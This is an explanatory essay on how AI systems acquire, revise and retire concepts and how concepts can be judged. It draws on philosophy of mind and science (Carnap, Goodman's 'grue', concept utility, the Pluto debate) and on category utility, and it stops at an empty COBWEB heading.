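# How AI systems come to use, revise and drop concepts, and how those concepts can be judged

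## What counts as a concept in an AI system, and what changes it

A concept in an AI system is a way of grouping cases that the system can apply to new cases and use in further processing. A spam filter groups messages, a chess program groups positions, and a language model groups words and perhaps also the things the words describe. In older systems, people wrote down most of these groupings in advance. Most present systems are neural networks, which form their groupings during training, so no one chooses the groupings in advance or knows all of them. Philosophers disagree about whether such groupings count as concepts.

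Engineers can train a network to name the object in a photograph by giving it many thousands of pictures, each with a label such as "car", "horse" or "boat". Although no label mentions wheels, some part of the trained network becomes active whenever a picture contains a wheel, and the part that detects cars uses this wheel detector. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) describes such a car detector in a real image network, which combines features for windows, car body and wheels. It also reports that a network trained to label scenes came to detect airplanes, presumably because an airplane is a good clue that the picture shows an airfield or a hangar.

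The network acquires its wheel detector through training. A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the results and passes a number on. The training objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers, in this case the error on the labels. An algorithm works out how a small change in each weight would alter the error, shifts the weights to lower it, and repeats this many times over the whole collection of pictures. Although no step of this procedure refers to wheels, weights that make some units respond to wheels tend to stay because they also lower the error on cars.

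"Car" in this example is a designed concept, one that people specified in advance. "Wheel" is an emergent concept, which Räz defines as one that is neither hardwired into the model nor among the labelled classes. A feature is a single component of the network's internal activity that responds to one kind of input. It may be one unit, but often it is a direction, meaning a fixed mixture of the activity of many units. A representation is an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses for that information. A feature is only a candidate for a concept, because a unit could respond to every wheel and have no effect on anything the network does.

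### Representations and abilities

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) sets out three views of what a concept is. Some philosophers hold that concepts are abstract objects, the meanings that words express. This view does little to settle whether a machine has concepts, because one then has to explain what it takes for a machine to grasp a meaning, and critics complain that "grasp" is a metaphor even for humans. The other two views are that concepts are mental representations and that they are abilities, and an investigator can look for either of these in a machine.

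On the representational view, the default in cognitive science, concepts are the parts that make up thoughts. Sue believes that Dave is taller than Cathy and that Cathy is taller than Ben, and these beliefs cause her to believe that Dave is taller than Ben. They can do so because they share parts, including one that stands for Cathy and one that stands for being taller. A machine with the concept of a wheel would need an internal state that stands for wheels and that it uses together with other such states in its processing, so finding out whether it has the concept requires examining its internal states.

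Defenders of the ability view think that inner symbols explain nothing, because one would still have to explain what gives the symbols their meaning. They think having the concept of a cat may simply mean being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about cats. On this view, a machine that can do both has the concept, whatever goes on inside it.

The two views lead to different conclusions about some systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a chess computer that plays as if it thought one should bring the queen out early, although its program contains no state with that content. The machine can count as having the thought under the ability view, but not under the representational view. But ability is weak evidence when two systems reach the same answers in different ways. A well-known classifier told huskies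 from wolves by the snow in the background. It had the ability on its test pictures, yet one would still hesitate to say that it had the concept of a wolf.

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a standard that borrows from both views. An internal state represents something only if it reliably carries information about that thing and the system's later processing uses that information. The book illustrates this with a language model that must choose between "is" and "are". A researcher first trains a simple classifier, known as a probe, to detect from the model's internal activity whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activity carries that information. The researcher then erases only that information. If the model now gets its verbs wrong, it was using the information.

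A third requirement, which is harder to test, is that a representation must be capable of being wrong. Suppose that flies trigger a certain state in a frog's brain, and that bees sometimes trigger it too. If the state meant whatever triggers it, it would mean "fly or bee" and could never be wrong. Philosophers usually deal with this by appealing to the state's function. The state is *supposed* to respond to flies because responding to flies was useful in the history that produced it. That history is evolution in the frog's case, and Millière and Buckner suggest that it can be training in a network's. If that is right, the process that keeps some internal states and not others helps determine what a network's concepts are about, as well as explaining where they come from.

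### Whether trained networks have concepts

Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) that language models differ profoundly from human minds but form internal structures that can usefully be compared with human conceptual understanding. One of their examples is a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images. When researchers amplify this feature, the model's output changes. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, reviews this evidence and accepts most of it, but cautions that amplifying a feature beyond its normal range does not show that the model recognises the bridge in every setting or draws every inference about it.

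Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, looks at similar findings and does not use the word "concept" for them, though his requirements are modest. He takes concepts to be fairly stable, revisable representations that have at least a little meaning and explain how an animal succeeds at certain tasks. A dog can have concepts if it treats another dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, and treats a third always as a threat. It then has separate representations of individuals and of roles, and can recombine them.

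Boge thinks networks instead have functional concept proxies. Given a set of tasks *T*, a part of a system is a proxy relative to *T* if it plays the same causal roles as a concept would in every task in *T*, but fails to do so in some task outside *T*. The wheel detector would serve as a wheel concept for sorting photographs, but might fail at a different task. Boge acknowledges that the definition is permissive. An automatic door presumably has a proxy for "person", because people put it there. Networks are special in that they develop proxies on their own.

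Boge has two reasons for caution. The first is that mental representation may require consciousness, and he sees little evidence of consciousness in present systems. The second, which he relies on more, is that concepts are plastic. A student who starts with a vague sense that epigenetics has something to do with genetics can keep adding connections to the idea for years. In Boge's view, training that minimises one fixed objective is arguably not enough to produce this plasticity.

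This second argument looks weaker for current language models than for the image classifiers that much of the literature discusses. Millière and Buckner point out that language models first learn to predict text and are then trained on other objectives, including human rankings of their answers. They also warn against inferring what a trained system can do from its training objective. Still, having more objectives does not amount to plasticity, and Boge's test, which alters the task slightly to see whether the connections hold, is still a good one.

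Freiesleben (2023) argues in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that claims that a network has learned a concept are usually too vague to be proved wrong. He proposes two tests. The part of the network said to represent the concept must become active when the concept applies, and removing or altering that part must remove or alter the concept's role in the network's predictions. He applies these tests to a prominent method for matching single units to human concepts. Even among the showcase units, the region that activated the unit and the region that people had marked overlapped by at most 30 per cent, and the method counted anything above 4 per cent as a match. In one network, up to 37 units matched "airplane". Removing units reduced performance on the affected classes by only about 8 per cent on average, though by 50 per cent in one extreme case.

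These figures are evidence against the idea that networks keep one concept per unit. They are much weaker evidence against concepts spread over many units, which later methods are designed to find. One such method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Freiesleben thinks that networks learn some human concepts and some that people do not use, such as a texture typical of sweaters. Räz adds that overlap scores cannot settle which concept a network has learned. Where a person sees a plane, the network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars, and both descriptions fit the available pictures equally well.

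Even if a system has an internal state of the right sort, it may not have the same concept that people have. Patrick Butlin, in *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021), argues that pure language models cannot understand human languages, because they perform only linguistic tasks. He is more hopeful about chatbots. According to social externalism, the content of a person's concept often depends on the community whose words she uses, so someone with a patchy or partly mistaken grasp of a disease can still have the concept of it. A chatbot's lack of perception would then be one more kind of incomplete understanding. If this argument works, a machine can have concepts with the same content as ours, but we would still know little about how well it can use them.

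"Concept" may itself be a bad category. In *Précis of Doing without Concepts*, Machery (2009) argues that philosophers and psychologists mean different things by it. Philosophers mean whatever enables someone to have beliefs and desires about, say, triangles, while psychologists mean a body of information about triangles that a person retrieves by default when sorting, inferring or understanding speech. Machery thinks this information comes in at least three forms that have little in common. A prototype of dogs is statistical knowledge of what dogs are typically like, exemplars are memories of particular dogs, and a theory of dogs is causal and general knowledge about them. Different experiments support each form. Tree experts often reason from causal mechanisms when they judge whether something true of one kind of tree holds for others, whereas many other findings about such judgments fit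 prototypes or exemplars better. Machery concludes that psychology should probably drop the notion of a concept.

Pino and Aguilera (2018), in *Machery's Alternative to Concepts and the Problem of Content*, challenge the proposal to eliminate the notion of concept, and Khalidi (2023), in *Concepts*, argues that concept is a real kind, given present knowledge. Robert O'Shaughnessy and Mark Sprevak, in the Croatian Journal of Philosophy's *Explorations in Human and Artificial Cognition* (2024), reply that the word has one core meaning, a container for stored knowledge about a single category. Whoever is right, saying that a network "has the concept of a dog" leaves open whether it compares a new picture with an average, with stored examples or with something like a rule, and these methods will fail on different pictures.

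This section began by defining a concept as a way of grouping cases that a system can apply to new cases and use in further processing. That definition is loose enough to hold however most of these disputes are settled. The requirement that the grouping extend to new cases comes from the ability view, and the requirement that the system use it in further processing comes from the representational view. Boge's proxies count as concepts under this definition, as do groupings that no human has ever made. The definition leaves open whether the system is conscious, whether its concept has the same content as the human concept with the same name, whether the concept sits in one unit or in thousands, and which of Machery's three forms it takes. It also leaves open whether the concept is any good, which has to be judged by separate standards.

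### What does the changing

If the wheel detector is a concept, it is ambiguous to say that "the network" could change it. Wu explains why most clearly. Having a concept is a different capacity from being able to get a new one, so a system that is skilled with the concepts it has may still be unable to get new ones.

Wu's main example is a map of six named places with passages between some of them. Two systems, A and B, hold the same correct table of the connections and run the same search over it. The search visits the starting place's neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on, so the first route it finds to any place is a shortest one. Both systems can answer new questions and find routes the mapmaker never noticed. Both then receive reports of a different set of passages between the same places, covering all fifteen possible connections. A writes a new table, while B keeps the old one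 and continues to reason correctly from it.

Before the reports arrived, A and B would have given the same answer to every possible question about the old map, so harder tests on it would not have told them apart. To prove this formally, suppose both start with the same map. A's update rule works out which map the observations identify and stores it, while B's rule returns the old map whatever comes in. A and B must then agree on everything about the old map and differ on the next one.

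This is a logical result and does not show that any actual network resembles B. One could reply that a system with many maps very probably has some way of making them. Wu allows this as an inference to the best explanation, but the support has to come from something other than the map reading, such as the system's history or its success with new environments.

The same reasoning distinguishes acquiring a concept from a description and acquiring it from examples. Suppose a device may or may not have a trigger, a gate, a shield and a charge, which makes sixteen combinations. At first, a device belongs to the target category if it has both a trigger and a charge. Then the rule changes, so that a device belongs if it has a charge and either a trigger or a gate. One system can take in the new rule when somebody states it, and then sort all sixteen combinations correctly. Another can work out the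 rule from labelled devices. In Wu's version there are six possible rules, and six well-chosen labelled devices are enough to identify the one in force. A system that learns the new rule from these examples will reclassify a device with only a gate and a charge, although that device was not among the six. A system that can only take in stated rules learns nothing from the same examples. It does acquire something when it is told the rule, but it depends on somebody who already knows the rule.

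Two systems may learn the same rule and apply it equally well until a reset, when one keeps the rule and the other returns to its starting state.

During training, engineers use a set of weights and a procedure that measures errors and alters the weights. Together, these can revise the wheel detector. If the engineers add pictures of cars with covered wheels, the resulting errors will lead the procedure to change the weights. When training ends, engineers normally detach the procedure and use the weights alone. The same weights then give the same response to the same picture, however often that response is wrong. A claim that "the network" can revise its concepts therefore has to specify whether "the network" refers to the weights alone or to the weights with the training procedure. Wu asks that it also specify the time, the kind of input and the resources.

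Much of the published evidence concerns the concepts a network has after training, not whether it can then acquire new ones. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on transcripts of the board game Othello and found information about the state of the board in its internal activity. When they altered this information, the network's predicted moves changed. This is strong evidence that the trained network uses a representation of the board, and evidence that training could produce one. The experiment did not test whether the trained network could learn the rules of another game from examples of play.

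A model can still learn in some ways while its weights are fixed. A language model's internal state changes as it processes a text, and Wu cites work by Johannes von Oswald and colleagues in which networks, on simple regression problems, carried out something equivalent to a learning algorithm within that state without changing their weights. An everyday example is when a user defines a made-up word at the start of a conversation with a chatbot. The chatbot may use the word competently for the rest of that conversation, but it will not have the definition in the next one unless some outside memory has kept it. In Wu's terms, the chatbot acquires the concept from a description but does not retain it.

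### Selection, revision and retirement

Over the life of a system, a concept can be selected, revised or retired. Selection is any process by which some concepts stay and others do not, whether or not anyone does the choosing. Revision changes which cases a concept covers or what follows from applying it. For example, the wheel detector might start responding to the tracks of a tank, or it might respond to the same wheels but have less influence on whether the system classifies something as a car. A concept is retired when it is no longer available to the system or no longer affects what the system does. A detector can therefore be retired while still present in the system, if nothing downstream depends on it any more.

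Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a network learns its representations "in a process of automated Conceptual Engineering". In philosophy, conceptual engineering means assessing people's concepts and improving or replacing them. The comparison has some merit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network can deal with new cases only to the extent that it has learned structure in its training data. Structure here means regularities that allow a shorter description, as when an equation and a starting position replace a long record of a pendulum's swing. Groupings that capture such regularities are often ones a person would also want. The philosopher Ezequiel López-Rubio, whom Boge quotes, says that visual concepts in networks emerge because they are "useful as intermediate steps" towards the final goal.

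Engineering normally involves someone who examines a thing and judges it against a purpose. Training evaluates only the network's output. The objective assigns a number to the errors, and the algorithm spreads the correction over millions of weights. No step picks out the wheel detector in a network that recognises cars, checks what it covers and compares it with an alternative. Calling this process engineering assumes that pressure on the output has the same effect as assessing concepts one by one, and that lowering the error makes a concept better. Both assumptions may hold in a given case, but they can easily fail. Photographs that show wheels mostly show tarmac too, and if a feature for tarmac lowers the error on cars as much as a feature for wheels does, the objective doesn't favour the wheel feature.

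## Standards for calling one concept better than another

Most people would say that "wheel" is a better concept than "tarmac" for recognising cars, even if both lower a network's training error equally. To defend this, they need a standard beyond fit with the training pictures. Philosophers have worked out several such standards, nearly all with human scientists in mind.

### Explication and the choice of a framework

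The philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought that people inherited their languages from a time before science, when speakers needed them for everyday practical problems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rudolf Carnap*, he blamed many philosophical problems on the inadequacy of these languages. His remedy was explication, replacing a vague concept with a more exact one that can serve the same purpose.

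In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Carnap gave four criteria for a good replacement for a concept. The new concept should be similar to the old one, so that people can use it in most cases where they used the old one. It should be exact, with explicit rules that connect it to other scientific concepts. It should be fruitful, which for Carnap means that it appears in many general statements, such as empirical laws or logical theorems. It should also be simple, but Carnap let simplicity decide only where the other criteria leave a choice.

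These criteria can conflict, as Carnap's example of fish shows. People once used "fish" for roughly any animal that lives in water, including whales. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one that excludes whales. The narrower concept is less similar to the long-standing use of the word, but it is more fruitful, because knowing that an animal is a fish in this sense lets someone infer a good deal about how it breathes and reproduces. Carnap sided with the zoologists and said that even considerable departures from the old use are acceptable.

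He gave no rule for trading one criterion against another, and a concept that is fruitful for one purpose may not be for another. An official who regulates hunting at sea may find a category that includes whales more useful than one that excludes them. Biologists who classify strictly by descent group an ancestor with all its descendants. Lungfish are more closely related to cows than to salmon, so any such group that includes both lungfish and salmon also includes cows. That group is exact and useful for studying evolution, but it hardly resembles the old concept of a fish. One therefore has to say which generalisations matter before using the criteria to compare concepts.

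Carnap's *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (1950) considers whole frameworks rather than single concepts. A framework is a set of expressions, with rules for using them, that lets people talk about a new kind of thing, such as numbers. Someone who has adopted the framework of numbers can prove that there is a prime number greater than a hundred. Some philosophers also ask whether numbers are real, apart from any framework. Carnap cannot think of any evidence that both sides would accept as relevant. He concludes that the remaining question is whether to adopt the framework, which is a practical question whose answer can be more or less expedient but not true or false.

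One of Carnap's examples is the use of real numbers in physics. Every measurement yields a rational number, a ratio of two whole numbers, so a physics that allowed only rational coordinates would contradict no observation. But a square with sides of length 1 has a diagonal of length √2, which is not rational, so physicists would have to give up ordinary geometry, and their work would become much more complicated. This is a good reason to use real numbers, but Carnap would not take it as evidence that they exist independently of the framework.

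The choice of a framework is practical but not arbitrary, because whether a framework is efficient for a given purpose is a factual question. Carnap expects the answer to be a matter of degree, and he compares the results people get with the amount and complexity of the effort they put in. The philosopher W. V. Quine objected that no sharp line separates adopting a way of speaking from accepting a claim about the world. Quine seems to be right about most changes of single concepts. For example, zoologists stopped classifying whales as fish because of what they had learned about whales. Carnap can accept much of this, since he says that theoretical knowledge usually influences the choice of a language, but that influence makes the choice less purely practical than his distinction suggests.

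### Two concepts that fit the same evidence

Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that past evidence alone cannot tell good concepts from bad ones. He invented the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before some future date, say the start of 2050, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then.

A thing is "grue" if it is either green and examined before 2050, or blue and not examined before 2050. Suppose jewellers have examined ten thousand emeralds so far, all before 2050, and found every one green. Every one is then also grue. Ordinarily, if all examined emeralds have had some property, we should expect the next one to have it too. For an emerald that a miner will dig up in 2051, this rule predicts green if we use the concept "green", and blue if we use "grue". The same evidence and the same rule therefore lead to contradictory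 predictions. Examining another million emeralds before 2050 would not help, because each would support both predictions equally.

The example concerns two ways of grouping things that have given the same result in every case so far. It does not require any emerald to change colour.

Which concept seems to involve a date depends on the vocabulary one starts from, so the date in the definition of "grue" is not a good reason to rule it out. Goodman showed this by defining a second word, "bleen". A thing is "bleen" if someone examines it before 2050 and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", which would mean "grue if examined before 2050, and otherwise bleen".

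Choosing between wheels and tarmac is a milder case of the same problem. Both features fit the photographs, but a system that relies on wheels would classify a car parked in a field differently from one that relies on tarmac. Engineers can test this by photographing such a car, whereas nobody can test the emerald case before 2050.

Goodman's own answer was that when two predictions conflict and the evidence supports both equally, we should prefer the one that uses the better entrenched concept. A concept is entrenched to the extent that people have used it, or another concept that covers the same things, to predict unexamined cases from examined ones. People have done this very often with "green" and practically never with "grue".

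Entrenchment gives the right result for emeralds, but it cannot be the only standard for judging a new concept, which has little or no record of use. Goodman addressed this by allowing a new concept to inherit some entrenchment from related, established ones. That helps with a new concept that resembles old ones, but less with one that groups things differently. Entrenchment also measures how often people have used a concept to make predictions, not how often those predictions came true. A sailor in 1800 could have defended the old concept of fish by pointing to centuries of use. Entrenchment is therefore better suited to breaking ties than to deciding whether a new concept should replace an old one.

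### Measuring the utility of a concept

In *Concept Utility* (2019), Paul Égré and Cathal O'Madagain propose a standard that a concept can meet without any history. O'Madagain restates it in *Epistemic Injustice at the Conceptual Level* (2019), starting from the idea that we want beliefs to be both plausible and informative. Someone who sees a bluebird lay a blue egg could conclude that all birds lay blue eggs, which is very informative but almost certainly false. She could conclude only that this bluebird laid a blue egg, which is certain but predicts nothing about other birds. "Bluebirds lay blue eggs" is a reasonable compromise.

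Concepts have two properties that correspond to these virtues. Inclusiveness is the number of objects a concept covers. The more objects it covers, the more one learns from a generalisation about all of them. Homogeneity is how alike the objects are, which O'Madagain measures as the number of properties they share divided by the number of properties that distinguish them. The more alike the objects are, the safer it is to generalise from one to the rest. Broadening a concept usually makes its members less alike, so the two properties have to be balanced across a whole conceptual scheme.

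Psychologists met a similar trade-off when they asked why people usually call a robin a "bird" rather than a "robin" or an "animal". *Machine Generalization and Human Categorization* (2013) discusses two measures that might explain this. Cue validity is the probability that a thing belongs to a category given that it has a certain feature, such as wings. In a strict hierarchy, it is always highest for the broadest category, because every winged robin is also a bird and every winged bird is also an animal. Category validity is the probability that a member of the category has the feature. It tends to be highest for the narrowest category, so neither measure explains why people prefer the middle level.

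O'Madagain applies the balance of inclusiveness and homogeneity to Pluto. Astronomers knew early on that Pluto was an odd planet, with an orbit tilted by 17 degrees relative to the other planets' orbits. But a separate category for it would have had only one member, leaving no others to generalise to. Then astronomers found Eris, which resembled Pluto, and soon many more such bodies in the same region. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union decided that a planet must orbit the Sun, have enough mass to be nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit, which Pluto has not done.

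An invented example shows how the balance can shift. Eight large bodies and one oddball are each described by ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether the body has cleared its orbit. The eight large bodies all have the same answer to six questions and differ on four, so their homogeneity is 6/4, or 1.5. With the oddball added, the nine agree on five questions and differ on five, which gives 1. The oddball alone agrees with itself on all ten, so its ratio would require dividing by zero. The share of the ten questions on which a group agrees is easier to use and puts groups in the same order. That share is 0.6 for the eight large bodies, 0.5 for all nine and 1 for the oddball alone.

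In his restatement, O'Madagain asks for a balance between the two measures but gives no formula for combining them. One simple rule is to multiply each group's size by its homogeneity and average the results over the groups in the scheme. Suppose astronomers later find seven more bodies like the oddball. The eight small bodies agree on eight questions, and so do the seven newcomers when the oddball is left out. All sixteen bodies agree on only three.

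| Scheme | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery: all nine together | 9 × 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Before the discovery: eight large bodies, oddball alone | (8 × 0.6 + 1 × 1) ÷ 2 | 2.9 |
| After the discovery: all sixteen together | 16 × 0.3 | 4.8 |
| After the discovery: the old nine, the seven newcomers | (9 × 0.5 + 7 × 0.8) ÷ 2 | 5.05 |
| After the discovery: eight large bodies, eight small bodies | (8 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.8) ÷ 2 | 5.6 |

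To make generalisations that are both safe and informative, it is best to group the oddball with the large bodies before the discovery and to move it out of that group afterwards. The best grouping changes even though the oddball and the purpose stay the same.

However, this result depends on how the groups' scores are combined and, just as much, on which questions are chosen. Summing the scores instead of averaging them favours giving every body its own concept, for a total of 16, which leaves no way to generalise from one body to another. Adding four rather trivial questions on which all sixteen bodies agree, such as whether they orbit the Sun, also reverses the verdict. The single group of sixteen then agrees on seven of the fourteen questions and scores 8, while the division into large and small scores only about 6.3.

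O'Madagain deals with this by fixing the list of properties in advance. He includes those that an observer can discern, mainly by perception, and explicitly leaves out properties like grue. He needs some such restriction because, as Satosi Watanabe proved in the 1960s, if every possible grouping of a set of objects counts as a property, any two of the objects are exactly as similar as any other two. With sixteen bodies there are 65,536 possible groupings, and any two bodies fall on the same side of exactly half of them, so every pair has a homogeneity of 1. The measure can compare concepts only once someone has decided which properties count, so it presupposes an answer to Goodman's problem.

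The real dispute about Pluto also depends on which features one counts. O'Madagain lists a potato-like shape among Pluto's peculiarities, but Pluto is nearly round. Slater (2017), in *Pluto and the Platypus*, objects that the discovery of other bodies like Pluto is a reason to expel it only if there is already a reason not to count those bodies as planets too. In the invented case, the equivalent would be to put all sixteen together, and the original list of questions provides the only reason not to. Margot, Gladman and Yang (2024), in *Quantitative Criteria for Defining Planets*, criticise the 2006 definition as vague and point out that it excludes planets around other stars. To guide a better definition, they examine how an algorithm clusters the bodies of the Solar System without labels marking which are planets. This makes the grouping less dependent on tradition, but someone still has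 to choose the measurements.

It may also be a mistake to look for a single best concept. Brusse argues in *Planets, pluralism, and conceptual lineage* that "planet" conceals two or more distinct concepts, each scientifically useful on its own. Whether a body has cleared its neighbourhood matters to a scientist who studies how bodies disturb one another's orbits, but much less to one who studies mountains and atmospheres.

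### Improving, adapting and eliminating

O'Madagain thinks some purposes matter more than others. The United States government once tried to redefine "torture" to exclude waterboarding, and the new concept would have helped it avoid the charge of breaking international conventions. But O'Madagain argues that the primary purpose of any concept is to help us form reliable and informative beliefs, because every use of a concept produces a belief, whereas only some uses affect any given political aim. A concept's usefulness for forming beliefs should therefore limit what we do with it for other reasons.

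This argument explains what is wrong with the redefinition of torture, but even if every use of a concept produces a belief, that belief may not be what matters most about the use. Matthieu Queloz raises a related question, which he calls the authority problem, about why people should let a new or revised concept guide their thought and conduct. "It supports better generalisations" is a good answer for an astronomer, but a patient's family or a judge may reasonably want a different one.

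*Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology* (Hopster and Löhr, 2023) describes a case where what people should do mattered at least as much as what they should believe. By the 1960s, ventilators could keep some patients breathing indefinitely although they showed no significant brain activity. Doctors and families did not know whether to call these patients alive or dead, whether surgeons were allowed to use their organs for transplants, or whether removing the ventilator would count as killing. The concept of brain death, together with ethical codes for applying it, settled much of this.

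Nobody needed the concept of brain death before the ventilator, and its introduction did not show that the old concept of death was defective. Hopster and Löhr therefore distinguish adaptation from improvement. People improve a concept when they make it serve some goal better than it did. They adapt their concepts when circumstances change and they want to preserve a function they would otherwise lose. The ventilator created a conceptual gap, because no existing concept fitted the state it made possible. Technology can also create an overlap, where two existing concepts with conflicting implications both seem to fit, as when an AI system can be described as either an agent or an object.

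Hopster and Löhr concede that a successful adaptation is also a kind of improvement when compared with the confusion that the new technology caused. The distinction between adaptation and improvement is still worth keeping, because the two aims call for different comparisons. Suppose a wheel detector helps a network recognise 95 per cent of cars. Manufacturers then start covering the wheels, and the figure falls to 60. Engineers retrain the network until it recognises 94 per cent of the new cars. The retraining did not improve on the original 95 per cent, but it was a successful adaptation because it recovered 34 of the 35 percentage points lost.

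Elimination aims instead to do without a concept. The usual argument for it in science starts from what *Conceptual Fragmentation and the Rise of Eliminativism* (Taylor and Vickers, 2017) calls conceptual fragmentation. A concept fragments when researchers find that a term they thought had one meaning has several, none of them privileged, and adopt different definitions for different theoretical uses. The paper's examples include "species", "memory" and "acid".

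Taylor and Vickers expect that a field will often end up with several definitions of a concept, each with a use, because of how researchers argue about definitions. Someone proposes a definition, critics find counterexamples, and someone else proposes another definition to deal with them. On one well-known account, to explain a fact is to deduce it from a law of nature and other facts. Critics pointed out that one can deduce the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow, although the shadow does not explain the height. An account of explanation in terms of causes gets this case right. It may fail elsewhere, but it remains useful for cases of this kind. Over time, researchers stop expecting to find one definition that suits every case.

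Some philosophers conclude that scientists should then drop the original term and keep only the more specific ones. Others want to keep the term and accept that it has many meanings. Taylor and Vickers reject both as general policies. Whether to eliminate a concept depends on the term, the context and the details of the debate, so it can be right to drop a term in one discussion and keep it in another.

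The concept of an acid suggests that a general term can be adequate for one discussion and not for another. An acid is a substance that gives up a proton on the Brønsted-Lowry definition, and one that accepts a pair of electrons on the Lewis definition. A student measuring the strength of vinegar can say "acid" without causing confusion. But boron trifluoride accepts a pair of electrons and has no proton to give up, so two chemists who ask whether it is "really" an acid may argue without disagreeing about any chemical fact. They should use "Brønsted-Lowry acid" and "Lewis acid" instead.

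Machery's proposal to drop the notion of a concept from psychology is an argument of the same type, and Taylor and Vickers list it among their more controversial cases. Their view suggests a compromise in which a researcher who wants to predict which pictures a network will misclassify should probably say "prototype" or "exemplar", while one who wants to know whether the network has any reusable grouping for dogs can keep the word "concept".

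### Two objections to judging concepts by their usefulness

All these standards are broadly pragmatic, since they are based on what a concept does for some purpose. A common objection is that this is circular, because judging whether a concept is useful requires concepts of the purpose, the results and the drawbacks. If those concepts are bad, the judgement may be bad too. Someone could test them, but only with further concepts.

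People can judge a few concepts at a time while relying on the rest, though nobody can judge all concepts at once from outside them. Otto Neurath, a colleague of Carnap's in Vienna, compared this to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea, plank by plank. Carnap allows for this kind of judgment when he treats the usefulness of a framework as a factual question.

Starting with bad concepts does not necessarily prevent their correction, as the emerald example shows. Suppose the miner in 2051 digs up a green emerald. Someone who thinks in terms of "grue" and "bleen" expected it to be grue but sees that it is bleen. She can tell that her prediction failed without using the word "green". In such cases the circularity does little harm, because the same failure shows up in either vocabulary.

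The reply is weaker when the disagreement is about which successes matter. Two astronomers with different lists of questions could each find that their own classification of the sixteen bodies scores higher, and future observations might never prove either of them wrong. Computer programs that score their own concepts have the same problem. Many use category utility, a measure that rewards groupings that help to predict features, but somebody has to choose the features. A pragmatic standard can therefore settle whether a concept serves a given purpose, but the choice of purpose has to be justified separately.

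The other objection is that usefulness does not seem to guarantee that a concept describes the world correctly. Navigators find their position by treating the stars as points on a huge sphere that turns around the Earth once a day. This works very well at sea, even though no such sphere exists.

Carnap says that the efficiency of our ordinary talk about things makes it advisable to keep talking that way, but he denies that this efficiency confirms the reality of the world of things. A concept on its own is neither true nor false. A navigator can calculate with the celestial sphere without claiming that it exists, but if she does claim this, her claim is false and astronomers can refute it in the ordinary way.

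A pragmatist can add that misdescription tends to cause more problems as a concept is used for more purposes. The celestial sphere is no help to someone who wants to know how far away a star is. Égré and O'Madagain's standard partly accounts for this, because it judges concepts by whether they support plausible generalisations about many properties, not by success at a single task. The tarmac feature is useful for sorting a certain collection of photographs, but it would be little help to someone who also wanted to know what cars have in common.

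This brings usefulness closer to accuracy, but the two can still differ, because some errors may never matter for any purpose that anyone has. A realist will say that a concept producing such errors still misrepresents the world. Carnap would ask what evidence could show this. If the realist can describe such evidence, finding it becomes another purpose for judging the concept.

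## Systems that score their concepts and keep the best

Some programs score candidate concepts one at a time and keep only those that score well enough, a step that ordinary network training lacks. Because people wrote the scoring rule, anyone can see its purpose and work out by hand which concepts it will keep. One family of these programs keeps categories that help predict the features of objects. Another keeps reusable pieces of code that make a collection of programs shorter.

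### Category utility

Mark Gluck and James Corter proposed category utility in 1985, partly to explain why people prefer middle-level categories such as "bird". The measure is based on the assumption that the purpose of categories is prediction. Someone guessing an object's features will usually do better if she knows its category. Category utility is the size of that improvement divided by the number of categories.

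Fisher (2024), in *Overview of Basic Cobweb*, gives the formula for a single class. The score of a set of n classes is the average over its classes:

CU = (1/n) Σₖ P(Cₖ) [ Σᵢ Σⱼ P(Aᵢ = Vᵢⱼ | Cₖ)² − Σᵢ Σⱼ P(Aᵢ = Vᵢⱼ)² ]

Here P(Cₖ) is the share of objects that fall in class k. P(Aᵢ = Vᵢⱼ) is the share of all objects that have value j on attribute i, and P(Aᵢ = Vᵢⱼ | Cₖ) is the same share within class k. The squares, summed over an attribute's values, give the chance of a correct guess for someone who guesses each value as often as it occurs. If 70 per cent of objects are red and the rest blue, that chance is 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58.

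Four objects each have two attributes, which can be 0 or 1. Two of the objects are (1,1) and two are (0,0). Each attribute equals 1 in half of the objects, so without any classes, a guesser has a 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 chance of getting each attribute right and gets 1 of the two right on average. If she knows that an object belongs to the class of (1,1) objects, she gets both right, which is one more correct guess than she averages without the class.

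| Grouping | Total gain | Number of classes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both (1,1) objects together, both (0,0) objects together | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Both (1,1) objects together, each (0,0) object alone | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Each object alone | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |

The last three groupings predict the features equally well. Their scores differ only because the total gain is divided by the number of classes, which favours the grouping with no needless concepts. Going from n classes to n + 1 raises the score only if the total gain grows by more than a factor of (n + 1)/n. A third class must therefore increase the total gain by more than 50 per cent, and an eleventh by more than 10 per cent.

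Category utility also avoids a weakness of the simple homogeneity measure. In the example of the sixteen bodies, four trivial questions were enough to reverse that measure's result. With category utility, an attribute that has the same value for every object adds nothing to the score, because a guesser gets it right with or without classes and its terms in the formula's two sums cancel.

### COBWEB

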